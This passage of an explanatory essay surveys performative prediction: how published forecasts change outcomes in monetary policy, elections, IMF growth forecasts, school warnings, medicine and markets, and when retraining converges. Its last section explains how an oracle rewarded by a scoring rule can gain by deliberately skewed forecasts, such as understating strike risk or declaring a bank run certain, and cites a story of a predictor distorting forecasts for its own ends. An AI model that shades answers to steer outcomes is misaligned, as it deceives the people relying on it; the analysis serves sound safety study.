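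The market's path avoids that mistake when traders already expect a change. But if the resulting forecast misses the target, the path doesn't show which alternative to choose. The traders are also trying to predict the bank, so a bank that followed their expectations would be following guesses about its own decisions. Bernanke said in his 2004 speech that trying to meet the market's expectations "quickly degenerates into a hall of mirrors".

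A forecast based on the bank's own plan comes closest to a fixed point, because it includes the bank's response to what it forecasts, but it still depends on the bank carrying out the plan. A bank may want people to expect high interest rates next year because that expectation holds down inflation now. By next year, the bank has already had that benefit and has a reason to set a lower rate. Woodford proposes applying the same criterion to every future date, for example by requiring any gap between inflation and its target to stay in proportion to the gap between output and its normal level. The bank will then have no reason to abandon its earlier plan if nothing unexpected happens.

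After badly underestimating the inflation of the early 2020s, the Bank of England chose Bernanke to lead a review of its forecasting methods. His 2024 report recommended modernising the Bank's forecasting software and models, dropping the "fan charts" it used to show uncertainty, and publishing alternative scenarios alongside the main forecast. It also recommended putting less emphasis on a central forecast based on the interest rates markets expect. The report left for later the decision on whether the Bank should publish its own planned path for rates.

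*Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), a paper on the themes of the review, found that the Bank's inflation forecasts had been accurate compared with common benchmarks, despite the large errors. This comparison measures the forecasts against what happened after the Bank had acted, so it can't show how useful they were for setting interest rates. With the scenarios that Bernanke recommended, the Bank could explain how it would respond to, say, a jump in energy prices. People could then learn something about its reactions without the Bank having to publish a single path for interest rates.

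## How much do forecasts change outcomes in practice?

The accuracy of the Bank of England's forecasts can't show how much they changed inflation, because that depends on what inflation would have been if the Bank had published different forecasts. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of influence in elections, national economies, schools and markets.

### Why a good record can't show influence

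Suppose a forecaster announces a 70% chance for each of 100 events, and 70 of them happen. Two different reaction functions could produce this record. If f(p) = 0.7, nobody responds to her forecasts, and she has estimated the chance correctly. If f(p) = p, the chance becomes whatever she announces, and announcing 30% would have produced about 30 events. The record contains outcomes only for the figure she announced, so it can't show which function is correct. *Performative Prediction* compares such data to an echo chamber, because data produced by using a model may never contradict it, even if a different model would do better.

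To measure how much forecasts change outcomes, the forecasts have to vary for reasons unrelated to the event. Otherwise, comparing high forecasts with low ones isn't very informative, because a competent forecaster announces higher figures when the event is more likely anyway. The radio station from the bridge example could announce a 50% chance of a jam on randomly chosen Fridays and 70% on the rest. With the reaction function given earlier, jams would occur on 65% of the first group of evenings and 55% of the second. The frequency of jams falls by 10 percentage points when the forecast rises by 20, so the slope of f is −0.5. The station can learn this without knowing why drivers respond as they do.

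But both of those forecasts are wrong, and few forecasters would publish wrong figures on purpose. Researchers therefore run experiments on volunteers or look for differences that others have created, such as a change of staff or a cut-off score.

For rare events, even the forecaster's accuracy is hard to establish. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes the political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, who argue that there have been too few American presidential elections to judge forecasts by their results.

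### Election forecasts and turnout

People who think an election is already decided have less reason to vote. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested whether forecasts have this effect by randomly assigning the forecast each person saw. Their experiment tests one way a public forecast could affect an outcome, by changing what many people believe.

In their first experiment, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race. Some saw the projected vote share of a candidate they agreed with, and others saw the candidate's chance of winning. Given the size of the polls, 55% of the vote and an 87% chance of winning described the same lead, but people understood them differently.

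| Forecast shown | Vote share people expected | Chance of winning people expected |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

In the second experiment, 1,171 people played an election game for money. Each player was on one of two teams, and gained $2 if that team won or lost $2 if it lost. Voting cost $1 and improved the team's chances. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a forecast with randomly chosen numbers. Compared with a forecast of an even race, one that put the chance of winning 20 points away from 50% made players 3.4 percentage points less likely to vote (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). A forecast 40 points away reduced voting by 6.9 percentage points. Projected vote shares had no detectable effect.

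Lower turnout changes the winner only if one side's supporters stay at home more than the other's. Suppose 51,000 people prefer candidate A, 49,000 prefer B, and 60% of each group would normally vote. A wins by 30,600 to 29,400. If a forecast makes both groups 3.4 points less likely to vote, A still wins with 51% of the vote. If it has that effect only on A's supporters, A gets 28,866 votes and loses. For A to lose this way, about 70% of A's supporters would have to see the forecast and respond as the players did.

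In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that the leading team's players reacted differently from the trailing team's. They suspect that forecasts affect the two sides less equally in real elections, because in 2016 the websites that published probability forecasts had mostly left-leaning audiences, who were more likely to see that Hillary Clinton was the favourite. That is a plausible reason to think the forecasts hurt her, but the experiments didn't measure whether they did.

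The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the ensuing argument in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). The election forecaster Nate Silver objected that participants had been underconfident, not overconfident. His objection had some support, since people who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning put it at only 70%. But the same people expected a landslide, and the expected margin may matter more to someone deciding whether to vote.

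Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen also found that probabilities give people more extreme expectations than margins do. But they found no significant effect on whether people said they would vote, even after combining four studies with 854 participants. The first experiment by Westwood and colleagues found no clear effect on intentions either. One of those researchers replied that 93% of the participants had said they would vote, which left little room for a difference, and that voting has a cost in the game but not in a survey. Gelman was unsure whether forecasts could swing an election, and thought the null result was too imprecise to settle the question.

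Evidence from real elections suggests that information about the result can substantially affect turnout. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. Exit polls report votes already cast, though, so they leave less doubt about the result than a forecast does.

### Optimistic growth forecasts and later recessions

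The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes growth forecasts for all its member countries, and many governments use them when planning their budgets. If a forecast is too high, a country may borrow against income that never arrives. *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (Beaudry and Willems, 2018) tests whether overly optimistic forecasts make recessions more likely, using data from 1990 to 2016.

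To test whether overly high forecasts cause recessions, Beaudry and Willems needed forecasts that were high for some reason unconnected with the country's prospects. Showing that recessions follow such forecasts isn't enough, because an unexpected recession makes the earlier forecast too high even if nobody read it. The IMF predicted only 24% of recessions a year ahead.

At the IMF, a "mission chief" leads the team that prepares each country's forecast. Some chiefs are more optimistic than others, and the IMF regularly moves them between countries. Beaudry and Willems rated each chief's optimism by the errors in that chief's forecasts for other countries. If a chief had covered Albania, Rwanda and Thailand, the rating they used for Rwanda came only from Albania and Thailand, so bad luck in Rwanda couldn't affect it.

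When a chief's rating was one point higher, the country's three-year growth forecast overshot by an extra 0.10 points on average. The estimates imply that a recession three years later was also about 1.7 percentage points more likely. If a chief affects the economy only through the forecast, then each full point of over-forecasting raises the chance of a recession by

1.7 / 0.10 = 17 percentage points.

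The estimate fell to between 7 and 10 points when Beaudry and Willems added a second measure of optimism, the error in the team's forecast for the next year. They summarise the effect as about 8 points, compared with an average recession risk of 25%. According to *The downside of great expectations* (2022), the American Economic Association's summary of the journal version, overestimating average growth by one point reduced growth three years later by about one point.

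Dividing by 0.10 also multiplies any error by ten. If the IMF were even slightly more likely to send optimistic chiefs to countries heading for trouble, and this raised the risk of recession under those chiefs by half a percentage point, the estimate would be 5 points too high. Beaudry and Willems think this is unlikely, because managers would have to know both how optimistic each chief was and which countries were at risk. The second measure is also questionable, because a standard test of whether the two measures were valid together failed at the 5% level when the analysis left out other economic conditions, although it passed when they were included.

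Forecasts seem to affect growth mainly through borrowing. After a higher growth forecast, private credit rose quickly and government debt rose from the second year. Growth also increased for about two years, then fell below normal from the fourth. A high forecast may be partly self-fulfilling at first and self-defeating later, so anyone who checked it after a year could conclude that the forecaster had been right. Some of these forecasts were high for good reason, so the figures are weaker evidence about the effect of mistaken ones.

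Beaudry and Willems found no significant effect in advanced economies, where banks, rating agencies and others also publish forecasts. An oracle's influence may likewise depend on how many other forecasts people consult. An honest but persistent bias would be enough for a goal-free oracle to do this kind of damage if governments relied on its forecasts alone.

### Accurate warnings that changed little

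From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department used a system that estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. The predictions could affect whether pupils graduated on time only through the decisions of school staff, who saw the scores and could offer extra help.

The system ranked pupils well. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found that nearly 97% of pupils it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it labelled high-risk. But those figures don't show whether the warnings helped. The high-risk group's graduation rate might have been 70% without them, or they might have raised it from 65%.

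To separate these possibilities, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils on either side of the cut-offs between risk categories. Suppose the system labels pupils high-risk if their estimated chance of graduating is below 80%. A pupil at 79.9% and a pupil at 80.1% are nearly identical, but only the first gets the label. If pupils just below the line graduate more often than those just above it, the label is probably the reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

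A higher-risk label was estimated to increase the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the label may have had no effect. The method also measures the effect only near a cut-off, so it can't show how much the system helped pupils at very high risk. If counsellors simply moved their attention from pupils on one side of the cut-off to pupils on the other, the difference between the two groups would overstate the overall benefit.

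Two earlier randomised trials of similar systems also found little benefit. In one, with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, roughly half the schools began using a warning system. After a year, the system had slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on suspensions or low grades. The other, a two-year trial in 41 schools, had similar results.

A lack of follow-up may explain part of this. The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores or systematically record what they did. About two-thirds of districts regularly logged in to see the scores, so staff were not simply ignoring them.

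Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of all the state's dropouts, and within a school, the available data on individual pupils added little to predictions of who would graduate. Perdomo and colleagues calculated that choosing pupils by the characteristics of their school and district would have raised graduation rates at least as much as using individual scores, provided the help worked equally well for any pupil who wasn't already very likely to graduate. Staff therefore learned little from the accurate individual predictions that would have changed whom they ought to help.

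### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A prediction can also make outcomes worse and look more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves this mathematically, but it uses simulations and a hypothetical example instead of patient records, so it doesn't show how often such harm happens.

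In one example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has serious side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether the patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.

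Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 60 survive whether or not they have radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. The model, trained on the old records, correctly forecasts survival rates of 60% and 40%, and the centre stops treating anyone whose forecast is below 50%.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow group | Survivors, fast group | AUC |
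|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only the slow group | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The last column shows a common measure of how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Twenty more patients die under the new policy, but the model's score improves because the two groups now differ more.

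A model's score can also fall when its use helps patients. Suppose the centre had at first treated nobody, then used the forecasts to find and treat patients with poor prospects. Survival in the fast group would rise from 20 to 40, and the AUC would fall from 0.71 to 0.60. An inspector who judged the model by its AUC would withdraw this policy, even though it saved patients, and keep the one that killed them.

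The average Brier penalty can mislead in the same way. Suppose the centre's previous model forecast 50% for everyone, giving a penalty of 0.25. The new model's penalty is 0.24 on the old records and falls to 0.22 after the centre withdraws treatment from the fast group. *Performative Prediction* divides such an improvement into learning, which is better prediction of the existing situation, and steering, which is a change in the situation that makes prediction easier. Here learning accounts for 0.01 of the improvement and steering for 0.02. The improvement from steering comes entirely from additional deaths, because a group with 20% survival is easier to predict than one with 40%.

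The model forecast 40% survival for the fast group but only 20% survived, so a calibration check would reveal that something had changed. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it can't have changed any group's outcomes. Either treatment decisions stayed the same or they changed only where treatment made no difference. This test needs records from before the model came into use, and it works only if nothing else changed in the meantime. If the model had forecast 20% for the fast group from the start, and the centre had never treated them, its forecast would have matched the outcome and nobody would have learned that radiotherapy could double their survival. The record is similarly misleading for Woodford's inflation indicator, which looked worthless when the central bank used it perfectly.

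The proofs cover only cases with two groups of patients, at hospitals that previously treated everyone or no one. Within those limits, the simulations produced harmful policies under ordinary conditions whose AUC scores rose, sometimes by more than 0.1. Doctors do use forecasts to decide whom to treat. For example, one score for small-cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

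Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly chooses which doctors or other carers can see the model's predictions, then compares how their patients fare. This measures the effect on patients directly instead of inferring it from accuracy. Choosing carers instead of individual patients also avoids having a doctor see the scores of only some patients, which may change how the doctor treats the others. American and European medical regulators have recommended monitoring models after release, but van Amsterdam and colleagues note that this guidance deals mostly with predictive performance.

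### Market prices that followed a model

On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. The Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on American government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Westwood and colleagues take this as evidence that such forecasts move prices. The mistake is useful evidence because it changed the forecast without changing the true result. But traders could see the same partial counts, and some may have made the same mistake independently.

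A theory can have a longer-lasting effect if traders use it to decide what prices should be. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as shares, at a fixed price. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a way to calculate what an option should cost, based largely on how much the share price fluctuates. *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) describes their work as creative tinkering guided by an existing theory of share prices. It did not begin as a summary of how traders already priced options.

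In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that traders' use of the formula then helped to make it true. Traders on the new Chicago options exchange bought options that were cheap by the formula's standard and sold those that were expensive. This moved prices towards the formula's values, and for some years the two matched well.

Option prices stopped matching the formula closely after the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. Since then, options that protect against a large fall have generally cost more than the original formula implies. The formula assumes that share prices move without sudden large jumps. It also shows how to offset the risk of an option by trading the shares, and before the crash many investors had adopted a version of this method that required them to sell as prices fell. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, use the crash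 as their main example of how such trading can change the market and undermine the formula's assumptions.

This evidence is weaker than an experiment because no one chose at random which markets got the formula. Option prices might have moved closer to it anyway as trading became cheaper and more competitive. Option prices can also match a formula for years while traders overlook the risk of a sudden fall in share prices, so the crash does not prove, as some critics say it does, that the formula never fitted the market.

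The episode also shows how small trials can mislead. An AI company could give a randomly chosen 1% of investors access to an oracle and measure how much better they did than the rest. In 1973 a similar trial of the option formula might have shown clear profits for the traders who used it, but it could not have shown what would happen when a large part of the market followed the same rule and tried to sell on the same day.

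## Does retraining on the results of its own advice make an oracle accurate?

When people's reactions make a model's forecasts wrong, its developers usually retrain it on newer data. The new version changes people's behaviour again, so the developers may have to repeat the process. Economists studied a similar loop in the 1980s, asking whether people who start with wrong expectations could learn Muth's rational expectations from experience. Machine-learning researchers took up the question separately in 2020.

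### Farmers who learn from past prices

Suppose farmers plant more when they expect a high price, and the harvest then sells at

price = 22 − 1.2 × expected price.

If everyone expects 10, the price is 10, so 10 is the fixed point. A forecaster who doesn't know this equation starts by announcing 11, and the farmers believe her. After that, she can announce either last year's price or the average of all past prices, counting her first guess as one of them.

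| Year | Forecast from last price | Resulting price | Forecast from average | Resulting price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 8.8 | 11 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 11.44 | 9.9 | 10.12 |
| 3 | 11.44 | 8.27 | 9.97 | 10.03 |
| 4 | 8.27 | 12.07 | 9.99 | 10.01 |

An oracle that uses last year's price as its forecast misses by more each year. Averaging all past prices works because it corrects the forecast by only half of the first error, a third of the second and a quarter of the third, so the corrections soon stop overshooting.

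Let b be the slope of the price equation, here −1.2. Forecasting the last price converges only if b lies between −1 and 1. Averaging converges whenever b is below 1. If b is above 1, a forecast that is too high produces an even higher price, so even a small correction goes the wrong way. Christiano (2023) traces the averaging result back at least to *Rational Expectations Equilibria, Learning, and Model Specification* (Bray and Savin, 1986), which studies farmers who predict prices by fitting a line to past prices and an observable outside variable.

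Averaging past prices helps when forecasts are self-defeating, but it can be very slow to correct errors when they are partly self-fulfilling, because a wrong forecast keeps producing prices close to it. With b = 0.9 and no random shocks, about two-thirds of the initial error remains at the hundredth forecast and about half at the thousandth. Forecasting the last price instead would halve the error in seven years.

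In 1989 Albert Marcet and Thomas Sargent extended the theory to people who estimate whole equations from past data. QuantEcon's *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models*, a lecture from an open teaching site, explains their method. Let T(p) be the average price that results when people expect p. After many observations, each new one moves the average only slightly, so the random shocks cancel out and the forecast follows

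dp/dτ = T(p) − p,

where τ is a clock that runs more and more slowly as data accumulate. In the farm example the right-hand side is 22 − 2.2p, which is positive below 10 and negative above it, so the forecast moves towards 10 from either side. Economists call such an equilibrium "E-stable", short for expectationally stable.

Marcet and Sargent also showed that, under their assumptions, the estimates can settle only at a rational expectations equilibrium. But they guarantee convergence only if people's equations include every variable that matters and the estimates stay within bounds. One version of the proof keeps the estimates within bounds by resetting any that stray too far. Developers could build such a reset into an oracle, but farmers are less likely to revise their estimates this way.

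The same conditions apply to the newspaper that forecasts a bank run. Averaging can lead it to 0.1 or 0.9 but not to 0.6, where the slope is above 1. The economists Evans and Honkapohja likewise show that a model of the economy can have several solutions stable under learning. The learning process doesn't favour 0.1, where the bank will probably survive, because the newspaper changes its forecast only in response to errors.

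### When repeated retraining converges

In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues proved a similar result for machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They considered a model that makes predictions about many people and has a list of parameters, θ. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people use the model. Each retraining finds the best fit to the data that the previous version produced:

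θ<sub>t+1</sub> = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ<sub>t</sub>).

If retraining leaves the model unchanged, the model is performatively stable. Their theorem uses three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the parameters change. If the parameters move by a distance d, the data move by at most εd. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance by which someone would have to shift the points of one to obtain the other.
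- Smoothness, β, limits how abruptly the loss changes. The gradient of the loss, which shows how to adjust the parameters, changes by at most β for each unit of change in a data point or in the parameters.
- Strong convexity, γ, requires the loss to curve upwards everywhere, at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2. This gives every set of data a single, clearly best fit.

Repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

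ε < γ/β.

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its original size or less. In the proof, ε limits how much a change in the model shifts the data, and β/γ limits how much that shift changes the best fit. If their product is less than one, each change in the model is smaller than the one before.

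In the farm example, the model is a single number and the loss is the squared error, so β and γ are both 2 and the condition becomes ε < 1. The slope of −1.2 gives ε = 1.2, and retraining on the latest price does diverge. Here the theorem's condition is the same as the economists' requirement that the slope lie between −1 and 1. But sensitivity measures only the size of the response, so slopes of −1.2 and 1.2 have the same ε, even though averaging works for the first and fails for the second.

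Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the three assumptions does not hold. In one of their examples, the response jumps at a forecast of one half, as the bridge engineer's did, and retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

Retraining can also cycle when people barely react. In another of their examples, the loss is a straight line in θ, which ranges from −1 to 1, so even a slight slope puts the best fit at one end of the range. People's response to the model then shifts the data enough to reverse the slope, and retraining alternates between 1 and −1, however small ε is. The guarantee also fails without smoothness, because a small shift in the data can then change the gradient a great deal.

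If an oracle is a large neural network, its loss is not strongly convex in its parameters, so this theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining will converge, though it might. The theorem also assumes unlimited data. With finite samples, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues required ε to be less than half of γ/β, and the number of samples their guarantee needs grows exponentially with the number of measurements on each person.

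Training on older data as well can help, as it did for the farmers. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier rounds reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. It also converged faster in their experiments.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, apply the theory to an oracle that announces one probability. If the oracle is scored with a strictly proper scoring rule, and each retraining finds the best answer given the last outcome, its forecasts follow the sequence p, f(p), f(f(p)), .... The sequence converges if the slope of f is always between −1 and 1. If each retraining instead moves the forecast a small step in the direction that would improve its score, the forecast converges from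 nearby starting points whenever the slope at the fixed point is below 1. Economists found the same two conditions for farmers.

### Slow reactions and missing data

The 2020 theorem assumes that people finish reacting to one version of a model before its developers train the next. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work that drops this assumption. In one setting, a fraction of the population responds to the new model in each round while the rest behave as before.

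Slow reactions can stabilize the process. If half of the farm market behaves as it did the year before, the price is the average of last year's price and 22 − 1.2 × forecast. Starting from a price of 11, a forecaster who always announces the last price now sees prices of 9.9 and then 10.01. But if people take years to respond, as they may when they change their finances to qualify for a loan, each retraining also needs years of data. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution to this.

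Borrowers rarely know the parameters of a bank's model, so some researchers now assume that people respond only to the predictions they see. In "outcome performativity", the prediction for each person changes only that person's outcome. This fits a school that gives extra help to a pupil with a low predicted chance of graduating, as long as helping one pupil doesn't take help away from another.

Even in this simpler setting, records from a single model can't show how pupils would have fared with different scores. Similarly, a forecaster who always announces 70% can't learn what announcing 30% would have done. Kehrenberg and colleagues found no dataset that records how a real population responds to the full range of models someone might deploy. Most experiments in the field add an invented reaction to an existing dataset, so they can confirm that an algorithm works under that reaction but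 not that real people react that way.

### Mistakes that the data never correct

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes what can happen when people learn only from what they actually do. In a self-confirming equilibrium, everyone acts sensibly given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would follow from actions nobody takes.

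Sargent used the idea in a model of American inflation, which QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria* works through. In this model,

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation) + shock.

The public knows the government's policy and predicts inflation correctly on average, so unemployment averages 5% whatever inflation rate the government chooses. The government wants to keep unemployment² + inflation² low, and its best policy would be zero inflation. But it doesn't know that expectations matter, so it fits a line to past inflation and unemployment.

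If inflation has averaged 5%, the public expects 5%, and the government finds the line

unemployment = 10 − inflation.

This line correctly describes the years when inflation happened to be a little above or below 5%. According to the line, zero inflation would bring 10% unemployment and a loss of 100, while 5% inflation gives a loss of 50. The government therefore keeps inflation at 5%, which produces more data that fit the line. If the government adopted a policy of zero inflation, the public would come to expect it, unemployment would still average 5%, and the loss would be 25.

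The outcome also depends on which variable the government's equation is fitted to predict. If the government predicts inflation from unemployment and then solves the equation for unemployment, it gets unemployment = 25 − 2 × inflation. It then chooses 10% inflation, and the new data support that choice too. Both equilibria are E-stable, so a government that kept re-estimating its equation could settle at either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a learner who fits the wrong kind of model and "converges calmly to a wrong model and a suboptimal policy".

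A government might escape high inflation by giving less weight to old data. In simulations from QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics*, a government that weighted all its data equally stayed near the high-inflation outcome, but a run of chance events occasionally led one that discounted old data to cut inflation almost to zero. *Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002) shows mathematically that such escapes recur. They are not a dependable remedy, because the government finds the better policy by luck and later drifts back.

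American inflation did not stay high. Sargent, Williams and Zha estimated that shocks in the 1970s led the Federal Reserve to misjudge the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and that by the early 1980s its beliefs had changed enough to explain Volcker's campaign against inflation. They argued that a self-confirming equilibrium alone could explain neither the rise in inflation nor its fall. This history is therefore better evidence that policymakers can correct a mistaken model than that they keep relying on one.

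### When small experiments mislead

In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) argue that if a false belief leads a government to try a bad policy, as in Lucas's examples, the results will eventually expose the error. But there are no such results when a false belief stops the government from trying a good policy.

Occasional experiments may not help. In one example, an international agency advises two countries to grant monopolies to a foreign investor. In 10% of years one country refuses, and the investor puts all its money in the other. In the agency's records, a country that refuses gains 0, while a country that grants a monopoly gains 3 in most years and 6 when the other refuses, or 3.3 on average. If both countries refused together, the investor would still invest, and each would gain 4. The agency's many records of one country refusing therefore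 support the wrong conclusion about what would happen if both did.

An oracle that learns from the results of its own advice could be in the agency's position. Suppose it advises the finance ministry from the earlier example, where firms have learned to wait for a tax credit. In a weak year, firms invest 90 if the ministry grants the credit and 70 if the ministry unexpectedly withholds it. If the ministry abolished the credit for good, firms would stop waiting and invest 95.

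Retraining would make the oracle's estimates of 90 and 70 more precise. If the ministry asked what would happen if it withheld the credit next year, the oracle would correctly answer 70. But the records contain no year in which firms had stopped expecting a credit, so the oracle can't learn from them that the result would then be 95. A ministry that took 70 as the result of abolition would keep the credit, and the next year's data would again match the forecasts. Convergence would make the forecasts consistent only with the policy they support. An oracle with no stake in the outcome could therefore help keep the worse policy in place.

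One of two solutions Fudenberg and Levine suggest is for the agency to work out the investor's response from what the investor gains from each choice. An oracle could similarly reason that firms have no reason to wait for a credit that will never come, but it would need a reliable structural model to do so.

The other way is to experiment, which means accepting a likely short-term loss to learn. In Fudenberg and Levine's simulations, a decision maker who valued next year's results at 90% of this year's never tried an option that she expected would lose an average of 0.5 per attempt, although it would have gained 0.5. The ministry's experiment would also have to last long enough for firms to believe that the credit was gone, because withholding it in a few random years would only produce more results near 70.

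The ministry would have to choose that experiment itself. An oracle could report that its data don't cover abolition, but if it changed its forecasts to see how firms reacted, it would be choosing answers for their effects and would no longer be goal-free.

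## Does rewarding an oracle for accuracy give it a stake in what happens?

Rewarding an oracle for accuracy may train it to choose answers for their effects, even if its developers never ask it to experiment on the public. The Brier penalty depends on how uncertain the event is as well as how wrong the forecast is, so an oracle whose forecasts influence people can lower its penalty by making the event easier to predict. An oracle that seeks the lowest penalty has a stake in the outcome, even though nobody told it which outcome is better.

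*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) traces the worry about oracles influencing outcomes to Armstrong and O'Rorke's 2017 paper. Abram Demski's later short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* illustrates this worry with a forecasting machine that seems to exist only to be accurate but ends up interfering with the world. One passage, quoted in the forum post *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, recalls George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever and calls it "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". Later in the story, part of the machine learns to think strategically and sometimes distorts forecasts for its own purposes. Training keeps that part because it is useful enough to make up for the errors.

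The post finds few real cases in which a prediction system made the world more predictable. Its main example is the spread of permanent surnames, which states encouraged or imposed partly because they made people easier to tax and conscript. Some of its other examples show an incentive to make the world less predictable. In a prediction market, a trader who pays five cents for a bet that returns $1 if an unlikely event happens can profit by making it happen. Whether a predictor gains from a more or less predictable world therefore depends on how it is rewarded, and scoring rules reward predictability more directly than markets do.

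### A better score for a wrong forecast

Suppose an oracle forecasts whether dockworkers will strike. The workers treat the forecast as a sign of what their colleagues will do, so a higher figure makes a strike slightly more likely:

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p.

The only fixed point is 0.25. The table shows the Brier penalty for that forecast and for some lower ones.

| Announced chance | True chance | Penalty for error | Penalty for uncertainty | Total |
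|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.20 | 0.240 | 0.0016 | 0.1824 | 0.1840 |
| 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |
| 0.10 | 0.220 | 0.0144 | 0.1716 | 0.1860 |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.2000 |

The total is 0.6p² − 0.2p + 0.2, which is lowest at p = 1/6, or about 0.167. An oracle that announces this figure understates the risk by almost seven percentage points but scores better than an honest one. Researchers call such a forecast performatively optimal, meaning it scores best once its effect on the outcome is counted. The honest forecast of 0.25 is performatively stable but not optimal.

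A small lie lowers the oracle's total penalty because the penalty for error starts very low. If the oracle lowers its forecast from 0.25 to 0.24, the error is 0.008, for a squared penalty of 0.000064. The chance of a strike falls by 0.002, which reduces the penalty for uncertainty by about 0.001, or sixteen times as much. As the lie grows, the penalty for error rises faster than the benefit, and the total penalty is lowest at a forecast of 0.167. The Fed staff in Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model might bias their forecasts because they were unsure how policymakers would react, but this oracle gains from biasing its forecast even though it knows the reaction exactly.

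The score doesn't favour good outcomes, though fewer strikes may be welcome. On the bridge, where f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the honest forecast of a jam is 0.6, with a penalty of 0.24. If the radio station announces 0.575 instead, a few more cars come and the chance of a jam rises to 0.6125, which cuts the station's penalty to 0.2388.

The newspaper's forecast of a bank run shows how much harm this could do. Honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected penalty of 0.09. If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the true chance is 94.6% and the expected penalty is only 0.054, the lowest possible. An oracle designed only to minimize its expected Brier score would therefore help to bring down the bank, even if it had no goal concerning banks.

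### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that switching to another proper scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. For every strictly proper rule and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they could construct a reaction function that has no other fixed point but gives a different forecast a better score. In their construction, the public's response is always smaller than the change in the forecast, so an oracle can have an incentive to mislead even when the public isn't volatile and only one answer is correct.

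They also showed that such cases are the norm. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero. With the Brier score, exceptions require a coincidence, such as a fixed point at exactly 0.5 or a reaction function that is flat at the fixed point. The theorem is less relevant to questions whose answers nobody reacts to. An alloy's melting point, for example, is the same whatever the oracle predicts, so the reaction function is flat and an honest forecast still scores best.

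The size of the error matters more in practice. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the event's true chance is p. For the Brier score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, G(p) = −p(1 − p). For an event with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound on the error of the best-scoring forecast is

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

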